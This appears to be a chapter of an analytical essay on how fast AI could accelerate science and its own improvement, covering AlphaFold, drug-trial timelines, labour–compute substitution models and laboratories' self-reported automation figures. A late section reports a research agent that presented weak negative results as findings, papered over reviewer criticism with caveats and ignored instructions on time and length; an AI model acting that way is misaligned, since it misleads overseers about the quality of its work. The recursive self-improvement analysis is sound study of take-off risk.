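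The evolutionary evidence comes from comparing the same protein in many species. If two amino acids touch in the folded shape, a mutation in one often makes a matching mutation in the other useful, so the two tend to change together. AlphaFold looks for such patterns in a large set of related sequences. It estimates how each pair of amino acids is arranged, and repeatedly adjusts these estimates so that they fit together in three dimensions. (If A is close to B and B is close to C, for example, A cannot be far from C.) It then places the atoms and refines the result by feeding it back through the network several times. It also estimates how accurate each part of its prediction is.

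AlphaFold was trained mainly on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures found by experiment. Its developers then used a trained network to predict the shapes of about 350,000 other proteins, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on these and the experimental structures together. This improved accuracy considerably, so AlphaFold benefited somewhat from practising on proteins whose shapes nobody had measured.

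In 2020 AlphaFold took part in CASP, a competition in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have found but not yet released. Its typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best team's was 2.8 ångströms. The competition also shows how to avoid part of the delay Kelly describes when he argues that people must check a simulation against the real thing at the real thing's own pace. The first measurements do take that long, but the organizers already had the experimental results, so they could check a prediction in moments.

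AlphaFold supports Ruthenis, because existing data contained enough information to predict most protein structures and humans had been unable to extract it. It also supports Kelly's claim that the data have to come from somewhere. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024) reports that researchers determined the first protein structures in the 1950s and that the Protein Data Bank had existed for about fifty years when AlphaFold won. If each of the 100,000 structures took one year of work, the program learned from 100,000 years of laboratory labour. A later learner can use the results without repeating the work, which makes AlphaFold a case of social learning on a very large scale.

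Nobody knows whether a better reasoner could have done it with a tenth of the structures. The experimenters didn't choose proteins to make the archive as informative as possible for a learning program, and many of the structures closely resemble one another. An AI that could choose the experiments might well have needed fewer structures, but it would still have needed a way to check its predictions.

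### Where the archive is thin

Drug designers need to know how a small molecule, called a ligand, fits into a protein. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024 by DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, is a co-folding model, meaning that it predicts the structure of the protein and ligand together. On one standard test, it placed about 81 per cent of ligands within 2 ångströms of the right position, against 38 per cent for the best earlier program. It could have done this by learning how molecules attract and repel one another, or by memorising similar examples in its training data.

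Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested this by disrupting the place where the ligand binds. In a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, they replaced every amino acid that touched the ATP. One version used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed nearly everything that had held the ATP in place. Another used bulky phenylalanine, which filled the pocket and should have pushed the ATP out. All four models still put the ATP in its usual place in the glycine version. In the phenylalanine version, some models moved it a little, and several predictions had overlapping atoms.

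They then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 protein–ligand pairs. In the pairs where it had placed the ligand correctly in the natural protein, it kept the ligand in the same position more than half the time after they altered the protein to destroy the binding site. The researchers did not make the altered proteins, so they based the expected answers on chemical principles. A ligand may occasionally stay in place for reasons they overlooked, but that can hardly explain half of the cases.

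*Pearl* (2025), which introduces a rival model, also reports that co-folding models often fail on new pockets and are biased towards the pockets most common in their training data. It adds that a prediction within 2 ångströms, which most tests count as a success, can miss contacts that a drug designer needs to know about.

The models have learned some physics, however. Proteins move between several shapes, and Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, devised a way to find the rare shapes that a model can produce and tested it on a model called Boltz-2. The method makes small changes to the random numbers from which the model builds a structure and tracks how the structure changes, much as a simulation tracks a moving molecule. Boltz-2 produced realistic movements, but it gave too much weight to shapes close to the crystal structures in its training data. He concludes that the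 model both learned physics and memorized examples.

Developers are reducing the problem. In February, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a system called IsoDDE and claimed it was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the protein–ligand pairs least like its training data. The company also tested IsoDDE on cereblon, a protein that helps cells dispose of damaged proteins. For fifteen years researchers believed that drugs could bind to cereblon in one main place, until a laboratory found a second, hidden site. IsoDDE located both sites from the amino acid sequence alone, though the evidence would be stronger if it had found the hidden one before the laboratory did. Clinical Laboratory International notes that outsiders cannot use IsoDDE and that the company has revealed little about how it works, so the claims rest mainly on the company's own tests.

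An inexact prediction can also be useful. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (2026) describes an apparent contradiction in earlier research. AlphaFold2 structures looked worse than experimental ones when researchers used them to reproduce known results. But when researchers searched for new ligands, both kinds of structure led to about as many, of about the same quality. If a program ranks a million molecules well enough that chemists can test only the best hundred, it saves nearly all of the tests, even if most of the hundred fail.

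### Work at the laboratory bench

A recent dispute shows how hard it can be to separate an AI's reasoning from the experiments behind it. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. The New York Times then ran the headline *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* A research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

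Both accounts could be partly true, because users can tell a model most of what it needs and still miss an idea that it then contributes. Claude may have saved years of laboratory work if it worked mainly from public data. But if it worked from the group's findings, the group had already done those years of work, and Claude's response time is a poor guide to how long such a discovery takes.

People also have to carry out experiments, and laboratory technique is a good example of tacit knowledge. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether language models help beginners with it. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work on a series of laboratory tasks either with language models or with the internet alone. About four people (5.2 per cent) in the group with the models completed the core series, against about five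 (6.6 per cent) in the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant. With so few successes, the trial could not distinguish moderate help from none, and developers have released much stronger models since.

### Ten years of waiting

Medicines are the clearest case of serial time, because a drug has to pass tests in people one after another. A phase I trial checks its safety in a small group. Phase II looks for signs that it works and for the right dose. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands of patients, and regulators then review the results. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, a report by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization and two research firms, gives the averages for that decade.

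| Stage | Average duration | Drugs that go on to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | 91% (approved) |

The four stages take 10.5 years, and about 8 per cent of the drugs that enter phase I win approval. The rest fail even though their developers had good reasons, from tests on cells and animals, to expect them to work. This is the best evidence against the hope that we already know almost enough about the human body to predict which drugs will work.

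Testing more drugs at once makes up for failures but does little to shorten delays. A company that tests thirteen drugs at once can expect about one approval after ten years. If it tests 1,300, it can expect about a hundred, but the first will not arrive much sooner. If an AI cut the time needed to find a drug from five years to an afternoon, the whole process would shrink from 15.5 years to 10.5, making it only about 1.5 times as fast.

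Better predictions do save time when each attempt builds on the failure of the last. At a 29 per cent success rate, researchers need about 3.5 attempts on average to succeed at phase II, which take 12.5 years if run one after another. At 40 per cent, they need 2.5 attempts, or nine years.

That higher figure comes from an early count of drugs that companies had discovered with the help of AI. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90 per cent had passed phase I and about 40 per cent had passed phase II. Only a handful had reached phase II, so the phase II rate could easily be luck. The phase I rate is more convincing, but it mainly shows that AI helps chemists design molecules that people can tolerate. Whether a drug works depends more on whether its designers understood the disease.

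Results from 2025 were mixed. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose a target and to design a drug, rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs. It tested the drug in a twelve-week trial with 71 patients. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20 in the placebo group, according to *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Nature Medicine, June 2025). Each of these groups had fewer than twenty people, and the trial mainly tested safety. In May 2025 another company, Recursion, dropped a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain because longer observation had not confirmed an encouraging early result.

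Most of Insilico's development time has come after it chose a molecule. The company says it took about 18 months to get from the target to a molecule ready for development, which it chose in early 2021. More than four years then passed before the phase II results were published, and phase III was still to come.

Dubach pointed out in *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds*, in early 2026, that American regulators had never approved a drug discovered by AI. This is weak evidence that such drugs don't work, because the first AI-designed molecules entered human trials only around 2020. At the average pace, even a flawless drug that entered trials that year would be approved around 2030.

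Human trials can go faster than their average pace, however. A reader of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* mentions that people designed an mRNA vaccine in two days. American regulators authorized that vaccine, Moderna's against Covid-19, about eleven months later, at the end of 2020. If an AI had designed it instantly, it would have arrived two days earlier. But eleven months is also about a tenth of the usual time for human trials, and this speedup didn't require AI. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew the result, the company overlapped stages that usually follow one another, and the disease was so common that enough people in the placebo group soon caught it to show whether the vaccine worked.

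### Fewer tests and faster tests

Of the ways to save tests that the supplement to If Anyone Builds It lists, some suit medicine much better than others.

An AI can first look for answers in existing observations. Millions of people have taken common drugs for decades, and their health records might show, without years of further waiting, that a pill for one disease also prevents another. But this evidence can mislead, because people who take a drug differ from people who don't, often in ways that nobody recorded. The records also contain nothing about newly made molecules.

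A fast test may be as reliable as a slow one. Einstein completed general relativity in late 1915, and astronomers did not test it on new data until the eclipse of May 1919, but a civilization with spaceflight could have tested it in less than a day by comparing clocks on satellites. In medicine, researchers sometimes measure an early sign, such as a substance in the blood, instead of waiting to see who falls ill. This has worked well for HIV, where the amount of virus in the blood predicts how a patient will do. It failed badly for drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Doctors expected the drugs to save lives because irregular beats predicted death, and researchers learned only from a large, slow trial in the late 1980s that patients on two of them died more often.

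Researchers can also combine tests and work out the individual results afterwards. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium. A chemist can give each compound a ten-digit binary number and prepare ten mixtures, the first containing every compound whose first digit is 1, the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. The mixtures that kill the bacterium show which digits of the right compound's number are 1, and the rest are 0. This takes ten tests instead of 1,000, as long as the compounds do not interfere with one another. The chemist must still wait for the bacterium to respond, which might take a day.

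The supplement's most ambitious suggestion is to build faster equipment. An AI could send a laboratory a single order for a bacterium carrying the genetic instructions for every drug it wants to make, or design bacteria that respond to radio signals, so it no longer had to wait for people to carry out its instructions. Nobody has built such a system, and developing it would take experiments too. The system would shorten the time people spend making and moving things, which is a large part of laboratory work, but patients would not respond to the drugs any faster.

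Sometimes a designer can avoid the question. According to the supplement, engineers gave the first GPS satellites one clock setting that allowed for Einstein's theory and one that did not, so the satellites would work either way. Doctors do something similar when they give a very sick patient two antibiotics before the laboratory has identified the infection. They can do this only because others have already tested both drugs.

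The Human Genome Project, the supplement's historical example, finished only a little ahead of schedule, even though reading DNA suited this kind of improvement unusually well. A laboratory can read one stretch without waiting for the result from another. The years after the project are better evidence for the argument. The cost of reading one human genome fell from roughly $100 million in 2001 to under $1,000 two decades later. Better machines produced this 100,000-fold improvement, but it still took human engineers twenty years, and cheaper genomes did not make clinical trials even twice as fast.

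### Amodei's estimate

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who was a biophysicist before he led Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI that surpasses Nobel laureates in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than people. He predicts that such a system would make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years.

He reaches this conclusion by asking what research needs besides intelligence. Cells and animals take time to grow, data may be missing, some systems are chaotic, and laws restrict what researchers may do to people. For these reasons he rejects the idea that an AI would transform the world within days. But he thinks a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, produce most of the progress in biology. Small groups often make these discoveries, sometimes years after they first became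 possible, so he expects that adding many talented researchers would lead to them much sooner.

A tenfold gain in speed requires waiting to take no more than a tenth of the time the whole job takes now. In the drug example, trials and review took 10.5 of the 15.5 years, so they would have to become nearly seven times faster even if thinking took no time. Trials and review of the Covid-19 vaccine sped up by more than this, so the estimate is not absurd for medicine. But that was in an emergency, for a disease that infects people within weeks, and such speed would have to become normal.

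Amodei thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs have small or doubtful effects. The usual statistical standards support this, since they require roughly 16/d² patients in each group, where d is the drug's average effect divided by the normal spread between patients. If d is 0.2, as for many existing drugs, a trial needs 400 patients in each group. If d is 0.8, it needs 25. An AI that designed much more effective drugs could therefore test them on far fewer people, which could shorten trials because companies spend much of a trial's duration finding patients.

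But a powerful drug reduces the time needed to recruit patients more than the time needed to observe them. A cure for an infection can show its effect within days. A drug that prevents dementia in healthy 50-year-olds would take decades to test, however powerful it was, unless researchers had a reliable early sign of the disease. A trial with 25 people in each group will also almost certainly miss a side effect that seriously harms one patient in 10,000.

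The tenfold figure is a judgement by someone whose company sells AI, and he did not derive it from measurements. It could be too high if human biology holds many more surprises like the heartbeat drugs. It could also be too low, because people have only seen how many experiments biology needs when humans do the reasoning, and AlphaFold showed that biologists had collected a lot of information they couldn't use. But to reach the 5,200-fold speed-up in the pinball discussion, an AI would have to fit a ten-year sequence of tests into about 17 hours, and many drugs take longer than that to have any effect.

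## AI research, where the experiments run on computers

AI experiments are programs, so researchers mostly wait for computers rather than for patients or cells, as drug developers and biologists do. An AI system could in principle run these experiments without a laboratory or volunteers. The results also contribute to recursive self-improvement, so if Good's intelligence explosion can happen quickly in any field, it should in this one.

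### What a trial costs

A trial in AI research usually consists of a training run and an evaluation. A researcher changes something about how a model learns, such as the mix of data or the rule for adjusting its parameters. She trains a model with the change and compares its scores with those of a model trained without it. Some trials need no training, such as when a researcher rewrites an agent's instructions and can test the new version immediately.

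The time such improvements take therefore varies widely. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a range from seconds, for a better harness around an existing model, to months, for a better pre-training method. By comparison, a successor to the machines that print computer chips takes decades. Training also takes time because its steps must run in order, with each adjustment to the parameters starting from the result of the one before.

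Researchers save computing by experimenting on small models. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat this as a multiplier on the number of useful experiments. If a laboratory can predict the result of a full-size training run from one a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand useful experiments with the computing that one full-size run would take.

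Small runs do not always predict the results of large ones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that pre-training methods improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for the largest. Over five years, those rates compound to about 8-fold at small scale and 98-fold at large scale. A laboratory that tested only small models would have missed most of the large-scale gain. Developers may have found methods that favour large models because they expected to build them, in which case an AI with few chips could look for methods that suit small ones. But if the benefits of the best ideas appear only at full size, finding those ideas requires paying for full-size tests.

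Companies appear to consider experiments worth paying for. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for the final training of models it released.

### When extra researchers need extra computers

Suppose an AI company could suddenly run a thousand times as many AI researchers but had no more chips for their experiments. How much faster it progressed would depend on whether labour and computing are substitutes or complements. Economists often describe such cases with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution. If the two inputs matter equally, the formula is

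research output = (½K^r + ½L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

K is the computing available for experiments, L is research labour, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L.

Both inputs start at 1, so output is also 1. Labour then rises to 1,000. If σ is 0.5, then r is −1 and output is 1/(0.5 + 0.0005), or about 2. If σ is 1, output is the square root of 1,000, or about 32. If σ is 2, then r is 0.5 and output is (0.5 + 0.5 × 31.6)², or about 266.

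| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | 1,000,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,500 | None |

When σ is 0.5, the equation is the same as the speed-limit formula for a project that is half waiting, so both give a ceiling of 2. A σ just below 1 also sets a ceiling, but a very high one, so showing that labour and computing are complements does not by itself rule out a large jump.

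Better researchers could plausibly replace some computing with thought, by choosing more informative experiments, designing them more carefully and learning more from small ones. Sceptics reply, also plausibly, that every idea eventually needs a test that uses a lot of computing. More chips would relax the limit, but not within weeks. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, which is only about 2 per cent a week. A hard take-off would therefore have to happen almost entirely on computers that already existed when it began.

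AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. With a fixed number of chips, a company can run more of these systems only by taking computing power away from experiments or by running each system more efficiently.

### What four laboratories bought

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. During that time computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily replace labour with computing should respond by using far more computing per employee, so the size of the response gives an estimate of σ.

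Their main version compares labour with the raw amount of computing and puts σ at 2.58. At that value, if pay doubled relative to the price of computing, a laboratory would use about six times as much computing per employee. Computing and labour would be strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would do little to prevent an intelligence explosion.

Their other version counts experiments near full size. It divides a laboratory's research computing by the computing it uses to train its main models, because a test that was nearly full-size in 2018 would be tiny today. Chips became cheaper, but models grew so much that each near-full-size experiment became more expensive. This version gives an estimate of −0.10 for σ. The economic model does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra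 experiments. The two versions use the same 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year, but support opposite conclusions about take-off.

Neither version deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing, a ratio that a news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the raw-computing version, this assumption matters little if the true ratio stayed steady. In the other version, it keeps the number of experiments constant in the data, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The estimate that OpenAI spent 90 per cent of its research computing on experiments implies a ratio of research to training computing of nine to one, not one to three. The two sources may define research differently, but a 27-fold gap shows that outsiders know little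 about this ratio.

The raw-computing version has better data but a doubtful formula. If it were right, taking the size of the main models into account should not change the answer, yet doing so moved σ from 2.58 to −0.10. The estimate also fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only the years from 2020, and to 0.89 when they calculated computing prices differently. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is on the complements side of the line. (In the equal-weights formula, it would set a ceiling of about 325.)

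In both versions, the staff numbers also include people who do no research, many of the salaries come from job advertisements and similar sources, and companies may have bought chips for reasons other than their price. Above all, the researchers in the data were human, and no laboratory's workforce grew a thousandfold while its computing stayed the same, so even a precise σ for ordinary changes might not hold for such an extreme one.

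AI companies could produce much better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

### When ideas get harder to find

Even if labour can replace computing, progress may slow because researchers make the easy discoveries first. Whitfill and Wu include this in their model with the equation

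rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ.

A is the efficiency of the company's algorithms, F is the research output from the earlier formula, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect the rate of new ones. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort among researchers working at the same time.

If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling the efficiency of its algorithms lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so labour grows in proportion to A. If labour and computing are substitutes, F eventually grows in proportion to A as well, and the rate of improvement grows as A^(φ+λ). Growth then becomes explosive if φ + λ is greater than 1. If the inputs are complements, the fixed supply of computing limits F, and growth becomes explosive only if φ alone exceeds 1. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because a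 constant number of human researchers could then have produced explosive growth without AI.

The size of φ + λ also matters. If it is 0.8, each doubling of efficiency takes about 15 per cent longer than the one before. If it is 1.2, each takes about 13 per cent less time. With a sum of 1.2 and a first doubling that takes a year, efficiency rises 1,000-fold in 5.8 years and would reach infinity after 7.7, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. Mathematically this is an explosion, but it takes long enough to count as a soft take-off. Whitfill and Wu report that earlier research found a sum above 1 possible, but with mixed evidence.

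### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues explain why even fully automating AI research might not set off the explosion that Good thought would "unquestionably" follow. Improvements could become harder to find, or a shortage of computing or data could stall progress. The researchers therefore ask when acceleration would be self-sustaining, meaning that AI systems would keep speeding up the growth of capabilities even if human labour and computing did not increase.

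Their condition multiplies three elasticities, each of which gives the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1.

They estimate the return to research by comparing how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate the last elasticity at about 6.5. The middle elasticity must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. That means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

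Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's researchers have estimated that AI makes them about four times as productive. If all of that gain came with those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent. Reaching the threshold would have taken a more than ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that acceleration was not self-sustaining over this period, and they think even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

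Their conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. The tripling comes from a 2024 estimate for pre-training, but they also list a 2026 estimate that progress across all of model development is tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and a true gain of 9 per cent would exceed it. If researchers have become only twice as productive, the gain is about 4 per cent a point, which is below the threshold under either estimate. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

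The gain per point is probably increasing, as Cunningham and colleagues stress. A step between barely useful models did little for researchers, while a similar step between capable agents can let the agents take over whole tasks. So acceleration could become self-sustaining even though it has not been so far.

It could also stop again. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing needed to train a model, and AI makes one of them 1,000 times more efficient but cannot improve the other. Training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient. Some improvements also have low ceilings. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, that share can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves whatever it can test with few resources and then slows until it can help with the rest.

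### How long a round takes

These equations treat improvement as continuous, but a new model cannot help with research until somebody has built it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term "generation time" for how long one round of improvement takes. Capability can approach infinity within a finite period only if the rounds shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into that period and their gains add up without limit.

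Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of computers and then work twice as fast themselves. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many are complete after four years. If each doubling must take at least one month, the first five take just under four years, and after that speed doubles every month, growing about 4,000-fold in a year. The minimum prevents infinitely many doublings in a finite time, but progress is still fast. Ord expects a broadly similar pattern, in which growth speeds up as machines take over the research, settles at a fast but steady rate, and eventually levels off. He notes that even if AI made research only ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress.

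Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar limit by a different argument. He compares how much an improvement adds to later research with how much harder later research has become. The ratio works like the number R that determined whether a skill spread or died out in a population. When the ratio is above 1, a small extra improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, but it can't multiply by more than the ratio in each cycle, however much research a company does in that time. If the ratio is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the extra gain at most doubles every six months.

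Burtsev also shows that companies can push the ratio above 1 together when none could do so alone. If each of two laboratories gets a ratio of 0.6 from its own improvements and another 0.6 from its rival's, the combined ratio is 1.2. Hanson's observation that ideas leak between firms would then be a reason to expect faster progress overall, as well as a smaller lead for any one firm.

A take-off within weeks would need short rounds of trial and error. Changes to a model's harness take seconds or hours, but Ord thinks such improvements would soon run out if the model underneath stayed the same. Pre-training takes months, mainly because companies choose to train very large models. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms made it about 700 times quicker to train a model as good as GPT-2, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Developers mostly used such savings to build better models instead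 of shortening their training runs. An AI trying to improve quickly could choose shorter runs, but its models would have to be smaller, and they would be less capable unless it found methods good enough to make up for their size.

### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company repeats with each new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Like a game of Go, the test has a clear score and a quick result. The speedups are weak evidence of how much faster Anthropic can develop new models, because engineers have presumably already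 removed most of the waste from the code they use for large training runs.

In another project, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents more freedom and asked them how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the score. The method that worked in these small trials did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

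AI models have also become better at judging what to try next. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step and asked various models what they would have done. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the human had made the better choice. Anthropic's best model won 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Because the test included only moments when the human had chosen badly, it measures progress between models but does not show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers.

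Figures for everyday work are large but hard to interpret. By May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, and a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A poll of 130 research staff produced an estimate of a fourfold gain, but the company believes the true figure was somewhat lower. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated gains of 1.4 to 2 times. People have to review all the extra code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this review has become the new constraint, which Anthropic calls a case of Amdahl's law.

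In September Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Even if that work had taken no time, and everything else had taken as long as before, the whole would have gone only about 1.35 times faster. This is a rough estimate, because a share of the work may not equal a share of the time. The 26 per cent figure is therefore compatible with Anthropic's other finding, that AI has not produced a sustained doubling of the company's rate of progress.

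Anthropic reported all of these figures about itself, and it used its own models for some of the judgements, including the ratings behind the 26 per cent. It has better data than any outsider but also sells the product. It has published results that make the effect look smaller, which is some reason to trust it. OpenAI's figures need similar care. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam reads the results of OpenAI's models on real research tasks as flat, even though the models had improved quickly on many benchmarks.

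Anthropic argues that great insights are rare in AI and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That resembles Hanson's view that many small insights matter more than a few large ones. It also supports the case for automation, since Claude is good at such work. But the company also says that progress depends mostly on how fast researchers can run experiments and how many they can run at once. If so, a shortage of computing will matter more as Claude gets better at everything else.

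### Two unpublished research questions

An independent test in the summer of 2026 gave AI agents research questions with no ready-made score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had to write its own paper on each question, and the original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would. The agent had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and separate credit for running experiments. It also had internet access, but could not look up the answers because the two papers were unpublished.

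The agent did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both of its papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. It had proposed research directions close to the authors' own, then dismissed them after tests on small datasets it had put together by hand or generated artificially. It presented the weak negative results as real findings. Within ten hours it had given up its most ambitious aims on both questions, and it never fundamentally changed its approach after that.

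The agent also asked other AI systems to review its drafts. Over dozens of rounds, these AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they found many of the faults that the human reviewers later pointed out. The agent responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. It also ignored instructions about how long to explore and how long the papers could be.

The agent finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent and hours still available, so ten times as much money and time would probably have achieved little. It lacked a sense of when a question is properly answered and when to start again. Researchers usually learn this from colleagues and from their own failed projects, and much of it is tacit. The models of take-off often treat labour as one quantity, but a thousand agents with the same poor judgement may achieve less than a thousand researchers would.

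The test covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the new versions and may have preferred their own approach. Blind review is also imperfect, since two separate NeurIPS committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions when given the same submissions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Companies have since released stronger models, so these results could already be out of date. They are still better evidence about research judgement than a speed-up on fixed code, because choosing what to measure was part of the task.

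### Gains that stay inside the data centre

AI systems could make AI research much faster and still improve slowly at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that make a system useful across the economy. Only the narrow ones need to feed back into research for algorithms to improve ever faster. Broad capabilities would keep pace only if better algorithms continued to improve them as much. That might not happen if the systems lacked data from the outside world, which is Reed's objection about missing practice, put in economic terms.

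Ord also argues that much recent progress comes from training on tasks with checkable answers, so even unlimited computing power might not make today's systems good at tasks where nobody can score the result. Efficiency could then rise almost vertically on a chart while AI systems still lacked many human abilities.

The limit may apply to parts of AI research too. Chen and colleagues divide the problem of choosing a research direction into judging whether an idea worked and deciding which questions deserve an answer. Better methods of checking can help a system with the first part but not the second. Reed warns that a system that also rewrites its own standard of success would be exposed to Goodhart's law. In Kirgis's test, by contrast, outside reviewers told the agents that they had failed.

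Narrow progress could still spread. Mathematics and much of programming also have checkable answers, so a narrow acceleration would cover a large and valuable area. Cunningham and colleagues add that a system trying only to raise its benchmark scores might discover the sample-efficient algorithm that Forethought predicts, or one that lets a system keep learning while in use. Anthropic suggests that models may lack good research judgement for a time and then acquire it, as they did the ability to explain jokes.

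Researchers could look for early signs of this by giving each new model both kinds of test. If scores on fixed tasks like Anthropic's training code keep rising while experts still reject the models' answers to unpublished questions, the gains are narrow. If experts begin to accept those answers, and models also need fewer examples to learn jobs that no AI company does, faster AI research is starting to produce the broad gains that a hard take-off would require.
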